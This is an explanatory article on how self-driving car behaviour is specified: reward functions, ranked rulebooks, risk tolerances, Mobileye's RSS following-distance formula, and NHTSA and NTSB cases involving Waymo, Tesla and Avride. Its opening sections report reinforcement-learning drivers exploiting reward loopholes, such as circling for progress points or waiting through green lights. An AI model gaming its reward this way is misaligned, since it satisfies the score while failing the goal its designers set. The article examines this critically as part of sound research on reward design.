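A reward for progress can also create loopholes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that drives in circles to collect the same reward repeatedly and never reaches its destination. This could happen if the car earned a point for each metre it moved closer to its destination but lost nothing for moving away. On a 100-metre loop, it might gain 50 points on the half that brought it closer, then complete the lap and gain them again. If it also lost a point for each metre it moved away, each lap would earn nothing. Abouelazm and colleagues found rewards based on speed or distance travelled, which a car can earn even while driving away from its destination.

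Knox and colleagues found nothing as blatant as circling in the driving papers, and they suspect that researchers had caught such problems by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process had chosen weights, watched how the software drove, and changed the reward until they were satisfied. This is a sensible way to find obvious failures, but the final weights may suit only the learning method and roads used in those tests. The designers may also have watched only short training runs, and longer ones could produce different behaviour.

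*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler loophole in Roach, an earlier system for the widely used driving simulator CARLA. Roach rewarded the car at every moment for matching a target speed. At a red light the target was zero, so a stationary car received the full reward. The simulated lights stayed red for a long time and green only briefly, and some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many lost this habit with more training but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

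A car can also break a rule because its designers and its examiners define the rule differently. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the study in which simulated cars dodged red lights through the oncoming lane, includes a manual review of 110 red-light violations. Only about 16 per cent involved the dodge. In the rest, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which was legal under the rules it trained with but a violation in CARLA. The cars also frequently failed to stop at stop signs. The researchers had not penalised this because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the cars usually stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. In 14 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations reviewed, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

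### Reward design since the study

Researchers still often choose weights by hand. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no clear guidance on how to balance the goals, and nine of the designs they examined left out comfort. The only method they found for checking a reward function was the set of tests from Knox and colleagues, which people have to apply by hand. The reviewers suggest ranking rules by priority instead of using weights.

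Newer papers still add up terms to get a single reward. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines rewards for progress and speed with penalties for leaving the lane centre and for crashing. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a weighted average of scores for speed, lane position and steering, and replaces that average with −10 if the car has an accident.

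Jaeger and colleagues instead give the car points for the percentage of the route it completes and multiply those points by a factor below 1 for each minor violation. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, for example, the car would earn half as much for every metre it drove too fast. If the penalty were subtracted, the points gained from faster progress could sometimes outweigh it. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and also subtracts one point. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car gains nothing by circling or waiting.

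The system with the new reward scored 64 out of 100 on a CARLA test, compared with 22 for Roach. It also trained on 30 times as much data, so the reward doesn't explain the whole difference. With small training batches, Roach's old reward did better than the new one, by 34 to 21. With batches four times as large, the old reward's score fell to 2 and the new one's rose to 38. A planner with hand-written rules scored highest, at 73, but it had advance information about the test scenarios that would not be available on a real road.

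The new reward fails the test that Knox and colleagues used in 2021, because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that beginners would not lose points for starting to drive. They can also point out that a car gets the full 100 points only if it completes the route without a violation, so the highest possible score goes to a safe driver.

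But no real car drives perfectly, so it matters how a reward function ranks imperfect drivers. Under this one, a car that completes 90 per cent of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest averages 94.9 points. Most people would prefer a car that never crashes but stops safely 80 per cent of the way through every trip, though it scores only 80.

Another approach is to train with many different weights. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of themselves. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) explains that this training used a range of weights, which produced a variety of driving styles. Designers no longer have to pick a single set of weights, but they still have to choose the range.

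The researchers who hope to drive in Tartu used the same approach and similar reward terms. For testing, they set the weights to the highest values used in training. At 50 km/h, the car then lost about 2.4 points for a collision and gained about 3.6 points per kilometre for reaching points along its route. Ignoring some small terms, a car that crashes once every two-thirds of a kilometre scores the same as one that stays parked. This reward function is slightly more lenient than the strictest one in the 2021 study.

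Even so, the software in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. A lenient reward can evidently produce careful driving if the software gets enough practice and can crash as often as necessary while learning. The leniency matters more when the software is at the limit of its ability and has to choose between a risky trip and no trip, such as in a snowstorm.

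A good safety score also doesn't guarantee that a car will fit in with human traffic. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that cars trained only among copies of themselves can learn driving conventions that are effective but alien to humans. They describe attempts to fix this by extensively adjusting the reward as brittle and labour-intensive. Some researchers now use language models for part of that work, as Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did for a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*.

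### Research simulators and commercial cars

None of this shows how companies tune the cars they put on the road. The 2021 study examined academic papers, most of them about simulated driving. The software from Jaeger and colleagues and from the Tartu researchers received the exact positions of nearby road users from the simulator, so it didn't have to recognise hard cases such as a woman with a bicycle in the dark. Jaeger and colleagues have not yet shown that their system works in a real car.

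Commercial cars may also have protections outside the score. Waymo, for example, checks every proposed trajectory in a separate layer, which could reject a dangerous trajectory even if it had the best score. Companies also test their software before release. Seven flawed research functions don't show that robotaxis run on similar ones, and Waymo's record over more than 200 million miles makes it unlikely that its cars use anything so crude.

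However, the "low damage score" behind Waymo's utility-pole crash in Phoenix suggests that commercial software can contain similar errors. Without access to that score and the weights used with it, outsiders can't calculate how many crashes Waymo's software would allow in exchange for a faster trip.

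## Ranking rules instead of weighing them

Designers can rank the rules to avoid deciding how much safety to trade for speed. A lower-ranked rule then matters only when the higher-ranked ones allow more than one option. Waymo's first school-bus fix worked roughly this way.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general method. The work was done at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv. A *rulebook* ranks rules by priority instead of combining them into one score. Each rule has a *violation metric*, which measures how badly a trajectory breaks the rule and is zero for full compliance. The rules can cover comfort or route length as well as the law.

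nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups.

### Breaking a rule as little as possible

A yes-or-no rule, like the basic red-light formula, doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones, so it offers little guidance when a car has to break it. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and a car must briefly exceed it to escape danger. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, which favors slowing down again quickly. But by that measure, two seconds at 90 km/h is a smaller violation than three seconds at 50 km/h. They therefore offer a second metric, which multiplies the time by the car's highest excess over the limit. Two seconds at 90 km/h now scores 2 × 45 = 90 and three seconds at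 50 km/h scores 3 × 5 = 15, so the car chooses the slower speed.

For collisions with people, their metric is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This energy rises with the square of speed, so halving the impact speed cuts the violation by about three quarters. Under such a rule, braking as hard as possible would have reduced the violation by Uber's car in Tempe, even when it was too late to stop.

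With a rulebook, the car can also choose when every option would break a hard constraint. Censi and colleagues don't forbid any trajectory outright, so the car takes the least bad one.

### Comparing two trajectories

Trajectory *x* is at least as good as trajectory *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* breaks less badly. In symbols, where *r*(*x*) is how badly *x* violates rule *r*:

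whenever *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), some rule *r*′ ranked above *r* has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. To keep things simple, they score three of the rules as 0 or 1:

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| *a*: blocked by the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
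| *b*: passes close by, within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| *c*: crosses the lane boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
| *d*: crosses it on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The blockage rule ranks highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance (leaving enough room beside the obstacle) rank between them, and at first neither outranks the other. Trajectory *a* ranks below all the others because it breaks the top rule. Trajectory *c* ranks above *d* because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. But *b* can't be compared with *c* or *d*, since it does better on lane keeping and worse on clearance, and no higher rule separates them. Censi and colleagues consider this useful because a shared rulebook can leave such choices to each manufacturer.

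A car still has to act, so its engineers must complete the ranking. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, and the car squeezes past in its lane. If clearance outranks lane keeping, the order is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*, and the car crosses the boundary. nuTonomy's planner behaved the same way under each ranking when the researchers tested both on a car overtaking a stationary vehicle.

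In another of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It will hit the obstacle unless it crosses a double solid line into a clear space. The rule against collisions outranks the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo that made a similar choice when a scooter rider fell into the road in front of it. The car swerved into the lane to its left and nearly entered oncoming traffic.

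Censi and colleagues prove that engineers can also extend a rulebook without reversing any strict preference if they rank two previously unordered rules, merge two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or add a new rule at the bottom. Inserting a rule higher up, however, can overturn any preference that the rules below it used to determine. This matters for a company that starts with an international rulebook and adds local laws, some of which will belong near the top.

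### How well a ranking matches people's judgement

A ranking of rules could still produce driving that people dislike. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a ranking at Motional, a robotaxi company. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways of driving through them, then showed people pairs of videos and asked which car drove more reasonably. Sixty-five people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs.

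Experts had written the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing these answers, with collisions involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the top. The rulebook couldn't compare 118 of the pairs, and on the rest it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9 per cent of the time. When a small decision tree trained on the answers handled those 118 pairs, agreement was 78.4 per cent. The median participant agreed with the crowd 84.1 per cent of the time, a figure slightly inflated because the crowd's answers included the participant's own.

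Much of the disagreement came from pairs on which people themselves were divided. On pairs where at least 90 per cent of people chose the same video, the rulebook and decision tree matched them 86.8 per cent of the time. Where people split 60 to 40 or more evenly, the figure was 57.4 per cent, not much better than tossing a coin.

A *random forest*, which combines many decision trees learned from the answers, had a higher overall agreement rate, at 82.3 per cent. But in one pair, where one car hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle, the random forest and another learned model chose the car that hit the pedestrian. The rulebook and 29 of the 34 people who judged the pair chose the other car. The overall agreement rate counts this error the same as a mistake about lane position, so the random forest's lead of four percentage points doesn't make it the better choice for a real car.

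The study covered only sunny weather on two simple maps, without bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. The other road users didn't react to the car, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether there had been a collision. The study therefore supports rankings for questions such as how much room to leave, but provides little evidence about busy junctions.

One pair revealed a weakness in the ranking. The first car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The first car did better under the rulebook because keeping to the correct side ranked above keeping a safe distance, but all 14 people who judged the pair chose the second.

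### How strict priority can stop a car

In that pair, a small violation of a higher rule counted for more than a large violation of a lower one. Under strict priority, even a slight reduction in a higher-ranked violation justifies any increase in lower-ranked ones, so the lower rules affect the choice only when the options tie on the higher rules.

Ties are common when the metrics count things that either happen or don't, such as crossing a line. They become rare when the top rule measures risk, because two trajectories hardly ever have exactly the same risk of a collision. In the earlier example of the car behind a cyclist, following carried the lowest collision risk, at 1 in a million. If collision risk ranks first, the rule about progress never affects the choice, and the car follows the cyclist even if the next junction is 20 miles away. If it can also pull over and wait at a risk of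 0.1 in a million, it does that instead.

The original rulebook compared completed outcomes, including what everyone else on the road did, but a planner has to choose before any of this has happened. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), by one of the original rulebook researchers, examines what happens when the rules apply to forecasts.

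A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour) towards some pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will enter the road whatever the car does. If the car slows down, the chance rises, because some pedestrians will think it is giving way. The rules, from the top, are to avoid hitting pedestrians, to stay in lane, and then, in no particular order, to keep traffic moving and to keep the passenger comfortable. The car has four options:

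| Option | Chance that someone enters the road | Speed if the car hits them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | No collision |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0.1% | No collision |

Under strict priority, stopping and moving over tie on the first rule, and stopping wins on the second because it keeps the car in its lane. The car would therefore brake sharply to a stop for people walking along the pavement, and presumably do the same for the next group.

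Slowing gently is the worst option by expected harm, measured as the probability of a collision multiplied by the square of the impact speed. It scores 1.75, compared with 0.225 for continuing, because the small drop in speed doesn't make up for a tenfold increase in the chance of a collision. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that slowing down isn't always safer, so a planner needs to predict how people will react to the car.

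### Tolerances and groups of rules

Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a tolerance. Any risk at or below the tolerance counts as zero, and above it only the excess counts:

violation = max(risk − tolerance, 0).

If the designers accept a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone, the car in the example keeps going. If they accept only a smaller chance, it stops, or moves over if they also tolerate a metre's deviation from the lane. The car can also choose to slow gently if the designers judge each option by its worst possible outcome and tolerate an impact at 13.2 metres per second but not at 15. The same four rules in the same order can justify any of the four options, so regulators who saw only the ranking would know little about how the car drives.

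A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would be far too high for a real fleet. If Waymo's cars, at their 2025 rate of about two million miles a week, passed one group of pedestrians per mile and took the full permitted risk each time, they would hit 2,000 people a week. A tolerance of one in a billion would mean about one collision every ten years. As with a hard constraint, someone has to choose this number, and small changes in it can lead to deaths.

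A tolerance also creates a sharp boundary. If the tolerance is 2 in a million, a car will accept a risk of 1.9 in a million to save one second, but it will accept any delay to reduce a risk of 2.1 to 2. A planner that instead ignores small differences in risk between two options can end up with no best choice. Suppose it ignores differences of less than 1 in a million, and options *A*, *B* and *C* have risks of 1, 1.8 and 2.6 in a million and delays of 20, 10 and 0 seconds. Then *B* beats *A* and *C* beats *B*, both on delay, but *A* beats *C* on risk. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed tolerances can't produce such a cycle, because the planner compares every option with the same threshold.

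*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) turns this into a procedure for finding a plan. Starting with the most important rule, the software keeps every plan within the tolerance or, if there are none, the plans that exceed it least. It then does the same with the next rule, using only the plans that remain. If time runs out, it returns the best plan it has found and a bound on how far that plan could be from the best possible one. Wongpiromsarn tried the procedure on a simulated motorway merge, with rules on collisions, forcing the car behind to brake, following distance and comfort. Two other 2026 papers on planning with ranked rules are *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*.

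Helou and colleagues had suggested something similar after all 14 people disagreed with the rulebook on one pair. A car could ignore a higher-ranked rule when the violation is below a threshold learned from people's answers. This seems reasonable for staying in lane or leaving enough room. It is riskier for collisions, because people watching videos can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

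Another approach is to rank groups of rules. Chang and colleagues collected 19 rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, and sorted them into seven groups, from safety-critical rules to passenger comfort. Designers can change the order of the groups to suit the situation. An ambulance on a call might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and a car with weak brakes might rank keeping its distance higher than usual. Rules of equal rank within a group can also be weighed against each other, so a car doesn't have to accept a huge violation of one to avoid a tiny violation of another. Grouping alone doesn't get a stalled car moving, though, because progress still ranks below safety.

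The grouped rulebook agreed with people 80.9 per cent of the time on the data from Helou and colleagues, or 81.8 per cent after the researchers tuned settings such as the minimum clearance. Choosing a separate order of groups for each scenario raised agreement to between 85 and 86 per cent. This last gain may be partly due to chance, because the researchers appear to have scored each order on the same answers they used to choose it. With 24 possible orders of the groups that could move and only about 18 pairs per scenario, the best order would look good even if context made no difference.

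How the researchers measured a violation also mattered. When they checked only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, rather than its whole outline, the rulebook changed its choice on 69 pairs. Agreement fell by two percentage points, more than they gained by tuning the settings.

### Should avoiding blame come before reducing harm?

In the double-line example, the other lane was empty. Censi and colleagues also consider a case where that lane has an oncoming vehicle, so the car must hit either that vehicle or the obstacle in its own lane. They split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that somebody else causes. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

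In a test of this with nuTonomy's planner, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop and couldn't avoid a collision. With a single collision rule based on impact speed, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in its proper lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. With the fault rule ranked above that one, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

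Swerving may gain very little. By these figures, a car that brakes in its own lane collides at about 4.1 metres per second. If swerving gave it one more metre, it would collide at about 3.4. That is a third less energy, but swerving shifts the impact from someone who was driving on the wrong side to people who have done nothing wrong. The estimate could also easily be off by a metre. Other drivers can plan around a car that stays in its lane, which is another reason to prefer the fault rule here.

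The fault rule works badly when the harms are very unequal. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road and the car can either hit them or scrape a parked van. Hitting the pedestrian might be legally blameless, while the scrape would be the car's fault. If fault strictly outranks harm, the car hits the pedestrian. The rule would also do little to discourage braking hard for no reason, because the law usually blames the driver behind for a rear-end collision. Self-driving cars have already been hit from behind unusually often. Companies also have a financial interest in avoiding blame, which may not match the public's interest in avoiding injuries.

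People seem to care who caused a problem. In one scenario that Chang and colleagues examined, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking favoured swerving to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The researchers suggest this was because the pedestrians had created the problem. This scenario concerned personal space, though, and people might judge differently if somebody were about to be hit.

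It seems best to rank serious injury first and to use fault only when the likely injuries are similar. Designers could sort collisions into a few bands of severity and have the car consider fault only when comparing collisions in the same band. The car would then scrape the van to save the pedestrian, but wouldn't swerve into an innocent driver to slightly reduce the speed of an already slow collision. The bands would have sharp boundaries, like the tolerances, and the car would have to predict injuries in a fraction of a second.

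Some cases would remain hard. Wongpiromsarn mentions a Tesla in Romania that hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. The person on the ground was far more vulnerable than anyone in a car, but the people in the oncoming car had no part in the emergency. Censi and colleagues think engineers shouldn't settle such questions alone, and national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

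## How fast to drive when a danger may be hidden

Many of these emergencies would have been milder, or never have arisen, if the car had been going slower a few seconds earlier. If the car in nuTonomy's test with two oncoming vehicles had been travelling at 8 metres per second instead of 9.5, it could have stopped in about 9 metres, within the 12 it had available. A planner's choice of speed therefore affects safety even when the road looks empty.

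Human drivers learn to go no faster than lets them stop within the distance they can see to be clear. For a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared (hard braking on a dry road), the stopping distance at speed *v* is

0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 7).

A clear view of 40 metres allows about 46 miles per hour, 20 metres allows 30, and 10 metres allows 20. To follow this rule, the software has to track how far the sensors can see, as well as what they detect. In fog or low sun, a camera may detect nothing ahead because it cannot see. NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded its investigation of Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility.

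The rule works for stationary objects. It is too strict for following another car, because that car usually needs some distance to stop too, and not strict enough for a child who may run out from the side.

### How much room to leave behind another car

The best-known attempt to express such judgements mathematically comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of formulas for the legal duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others. RSS starts from what its designers call common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited.

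For one car following another, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the car behind and the car in front.
- *ρ* (rho) is the time the car behind takes to respond.
- *a* is the hardest it might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
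- *B* is the hardest the car in front is assumed to brake.

The first three terms add up to the furthest the car behind could travel before it stops. The last term is the shortest distance in which the car in front could stop. If the gap falls below *d*, perhaps because another car has cut in, the car behind must start braking within *ρ* seconds, at a rate of at least *b*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. Then

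*d* = 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.9 − 11.2 ≈ 22 metres.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The last column of this table shows roughly how many cars an hour one lane could carry if everybody kept the gap, assuming cars 4.5 metres long:

| Assumptions | Safe gap (metres) | Cars per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 22 | 1,850 |
| Response takes 1 second | 33 | 1,300 |
| Car in front brakes at 6 at most | 18 | 2,150 |
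| Car behind brakes at 6 or more | 13 | 2,750 |
| Car in front could stop instantly | 33 | 1,300 |

Each of these numbers depends on a judgement about acceptable risk. If designers assume that the car in front will never brake harder than 6, and it brakes at 8, a car following at 18 metres could hit it at about 12 miles per hour. This is the worst case, in which the following car accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 4. Designers could avoid this by assuming the car in front can stop instantly, but the lane would then carry 30 per cent fewer cars than in the first row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the values, which could differ for human drivers and for wet or icy roads.

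Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone on the road followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the part about following distance with a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof. This rules out mistakes in the formula, but a proof can't settle whether a regulator should assume that other cars brake at 6 or 8 m/s². *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive driving, which is acceptable, and aggressive driving, which isn't, depends on what a particular society accepts.

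### A child behind a parked car

RSS also needs assumptions about things the car can't see. On a motorway, the car in front might be hiding a stationary one and swerve around it at the last moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. (Half a second to react would add another 15.) They note that motorway drivers commonly leave much less than 45 metres. RSS therefore lets a car assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of them.

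It also assumes that a child who may be standing behind a parked car won't run out. The opposite assumption would make driving impossible. Suppose a child runs at 3 metres per second from behind a van that is 1 metre to the side of the car's path. She will be in front of the car a third of a second after she becomes visible, and a car that needs half a second to react won't yet have started braking. With unlucky timing, the car would hit her whatever its speed. Driving slowly still makes a collision less likely and less severe.

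The table shows what happens if a child steps into the lane 5 metres ahead, again with half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared:

| Speed (mph) | Stopping distance (metres) | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | Stops 1.3 metres short |
| 15 | 6.6 | Hits the child at 10 mph |
| 17 | 7.9 | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 20 | 10.2 | Hits the child at 19 mph |
| 25 | 14.5 | Hits the child at 25 mph |

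At 25 miles per hour, the car reaches the child before it begins to brake. Driving just 2 miles per hour faster, at 17 instead of 15, adds 4 miles per hour to the impact speed, because the car travels farther before it brakes and then has more speed to lose.

Slowing down adds little time to a trip if the car does it only in the right places. Passing 100 metres of parked cars at 10 miles per hour instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20 and preventing a serious injury is worth $1 million. The nine seconds are then worth 5 cents, and slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents at least one serious injury in every 20 million passes. (Both values are invented, and the calculation leaves out any drivers held up behind.) It seems very likely to do so outside a primary school at half past eight on a weekday morning. On the same street at three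 in the morning, children might be thousands of times rarer, and slowing down would probably not be worthwhile. Driving a whole three-mile trip at 10 miles per hour instead of 25 would take 18 minutes instead of seven, and few passengers would accept that.

The right speed therefore depends on how likely it is that a child is hidden nearby, which people judge from clues such as a school sign, the time of day, a ball in the road or a row of cars with their doors opening. RSS can take such clues into account, because its assumptions about how fast hidden road users may be moving can vary with the location and with who has priority. It gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street. A regulator could require cars to allow for running children near schools at certain times. But someone has to set the parameters that way, because the default assumption allows the car to keep its speed.

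A car can also reduce the risk without slowing down, by moving away from the parked cars. Another metre of space gives the car a third of a second more before a child running at 3 metres per second reaches its path. At 17 miles per hour, the car travels 2.5 metres in that time. On a narrow street, though, moving over a metre may put the car on the wrong side of the road.

### The Santa Monica collision

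On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. It was about 8.30 a.m., dry and clear. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, then turned left and drove on at 17 miles per hour. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the same stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked but struck her near its right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left.

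Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. It said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14, so if Waymo is right, its car's quick reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

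Waymo's figures are plausible. If the car and the human both braked at 7 metres per second squared, a reaction only about 0.3 seconds sooner by the car would explain the difference between 6 and 14 miles per hour. But the comparison seems to assume that the human was also driving at 17 miles per hour. Waymo's earlier research (Waymo, 2022) modelled how quickly an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent. Such a model can show what happens after a child appears, but not whether a careful driver would have been going slower beforehand.

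The Waymo might have avoided hitting the girl if it had been going slightly slower. Braking at a steady rate over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. The Waymo's braking took off at least 17² − 6² = 253 (in miles per hour squared), which is the square of 15.9. If the car had been travelling at 15 miles per hour and braked just as hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. This estimate is rough, because Waymo's speeds are approximate and a slower car would have been further back when she ran out. Being further back might also have helped, since she needed only a moment longer to get clear. But a faster car might also have missed her by passing first, so we can't tell from one collision which speed was best.

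The speed limit makes the case harder to judge. The collision happened in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone, so the Waymo was well within the limit. But a 15-mile-per-hour zone ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, and a car travelling at 17 miles per hour covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car could also have left the slower zone at 15 and reached 17 in less than half a second with normal acceleration. Its speed record would show which happened.

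Either way, a careful driver would still expect danger just beyond the end of the zone. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days after the collision to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children about. The agency also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and said it would examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave in and around school zones. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary facts in March.

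On the published facts, it seems likely that many careful drivers would have passed that queue at less than 17 mph, though plenty of parents on the school run probably don't drive that slowly. Waymo's choice of comparison matters because its car may have done well compared with an average driver but not compared with a cautious local parent.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a new model of a "careful, competent" human driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the model's main advance is reproducing a driver's behaviour leading up to a crash. If this includes how fast people choose to drive past a school, the model could help answer NHTSA's question.

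### Letting drivers choose how the car behaves

Drivers of Tesla's driver-assistance cars can choose between *driving profiles*, which make the car gentler or more hurried. In October 2025, days after NHTSA opened its investigation into traffic violations, Tesla introduced a profile called "Mad Max". According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026), this profile ignores speed limits.

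A profile is a convenient way to tell a car about preferences it can't guess, such as whether its passenger minds firm braking. But it also lets one person accept risks for others. The car in the parked-car example needs 25 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour, compared with 14.5 metres from 25 miles per hour. It would be more defensible to let profiles change comfort, lane choice and how readily the car overtakes, but not the speed limit.

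Tesla has had to withdraw one such option. In early 2022, it recalled about 54,000 cars because a feature of its Full Self-Driving software let them roll at up to 5.6 miles per hour through some junctions with stop signs on every approach. The feature worked only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled it with a software update.

Many human drivers do the same, and a car moving that slowly can stop in less than 2 metres. But a rolling stop saves only about 1.25 seconds over a momentary full stop, if the car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A full stop also gives a driver or sensors time to detect somebody they missed on the approach. The feature skipped the stop whenever the sensors had found nobody, so it offered no protection when they had missed someone.

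Nobody aboard a robotaxi is responsible for its speed, so the company's choice is final. NHTSA (2026) opened a file on 9 October to consider a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The agency lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries.

This evidence is weak so far. A petition is a request for an investigation, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny it, according to Infobae. A video may not show the car's exact speed or whether the school's limit was in force. But a similar concern arose when Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025. NHTSA asked for information about online videos that seemed to show one car speeding and another in the wrong lane, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues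 Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

If the claim is true, the cars may have failed to detect the school's lower limit or the times when it applied. Or they may have detected it and exceeded it because Tesla allows them some margin. In a 15-mile-per-hour zone, a margin of 5 miles per hour, which may seem small on a main road, raises the stopping distance from 6.6 metres to 10.2.

### What counts as too assertive

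In May 2026, NHTSA was investigating Avride, a company whose self-driving cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, and said that the cars' behaviour might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". NHTSA (2026) had reviewed videos of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or directly into their path, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. A human operator was in the driver's seat every time. Avride has said that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users' actions triggered many of them.

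Assertiveness and incompetence need different fixes. If a car detects another vehicle close behind in the next lane and moves over anyway, its planner accepts gaps that are too small. Designers can fix this with a larger minimum gap, such as the 22 metres that RSS gave for two cars at 30 miles per hour. If the car misjudged where the other vehicle was, a larger minimum would help less, because the planner would measure it from the wrong position. Hitting a stationary object is hard to explain as assertiveness unless the car was deliberately squeezing past. NHTSA's summary doesn't identify which explanation fits each crash.

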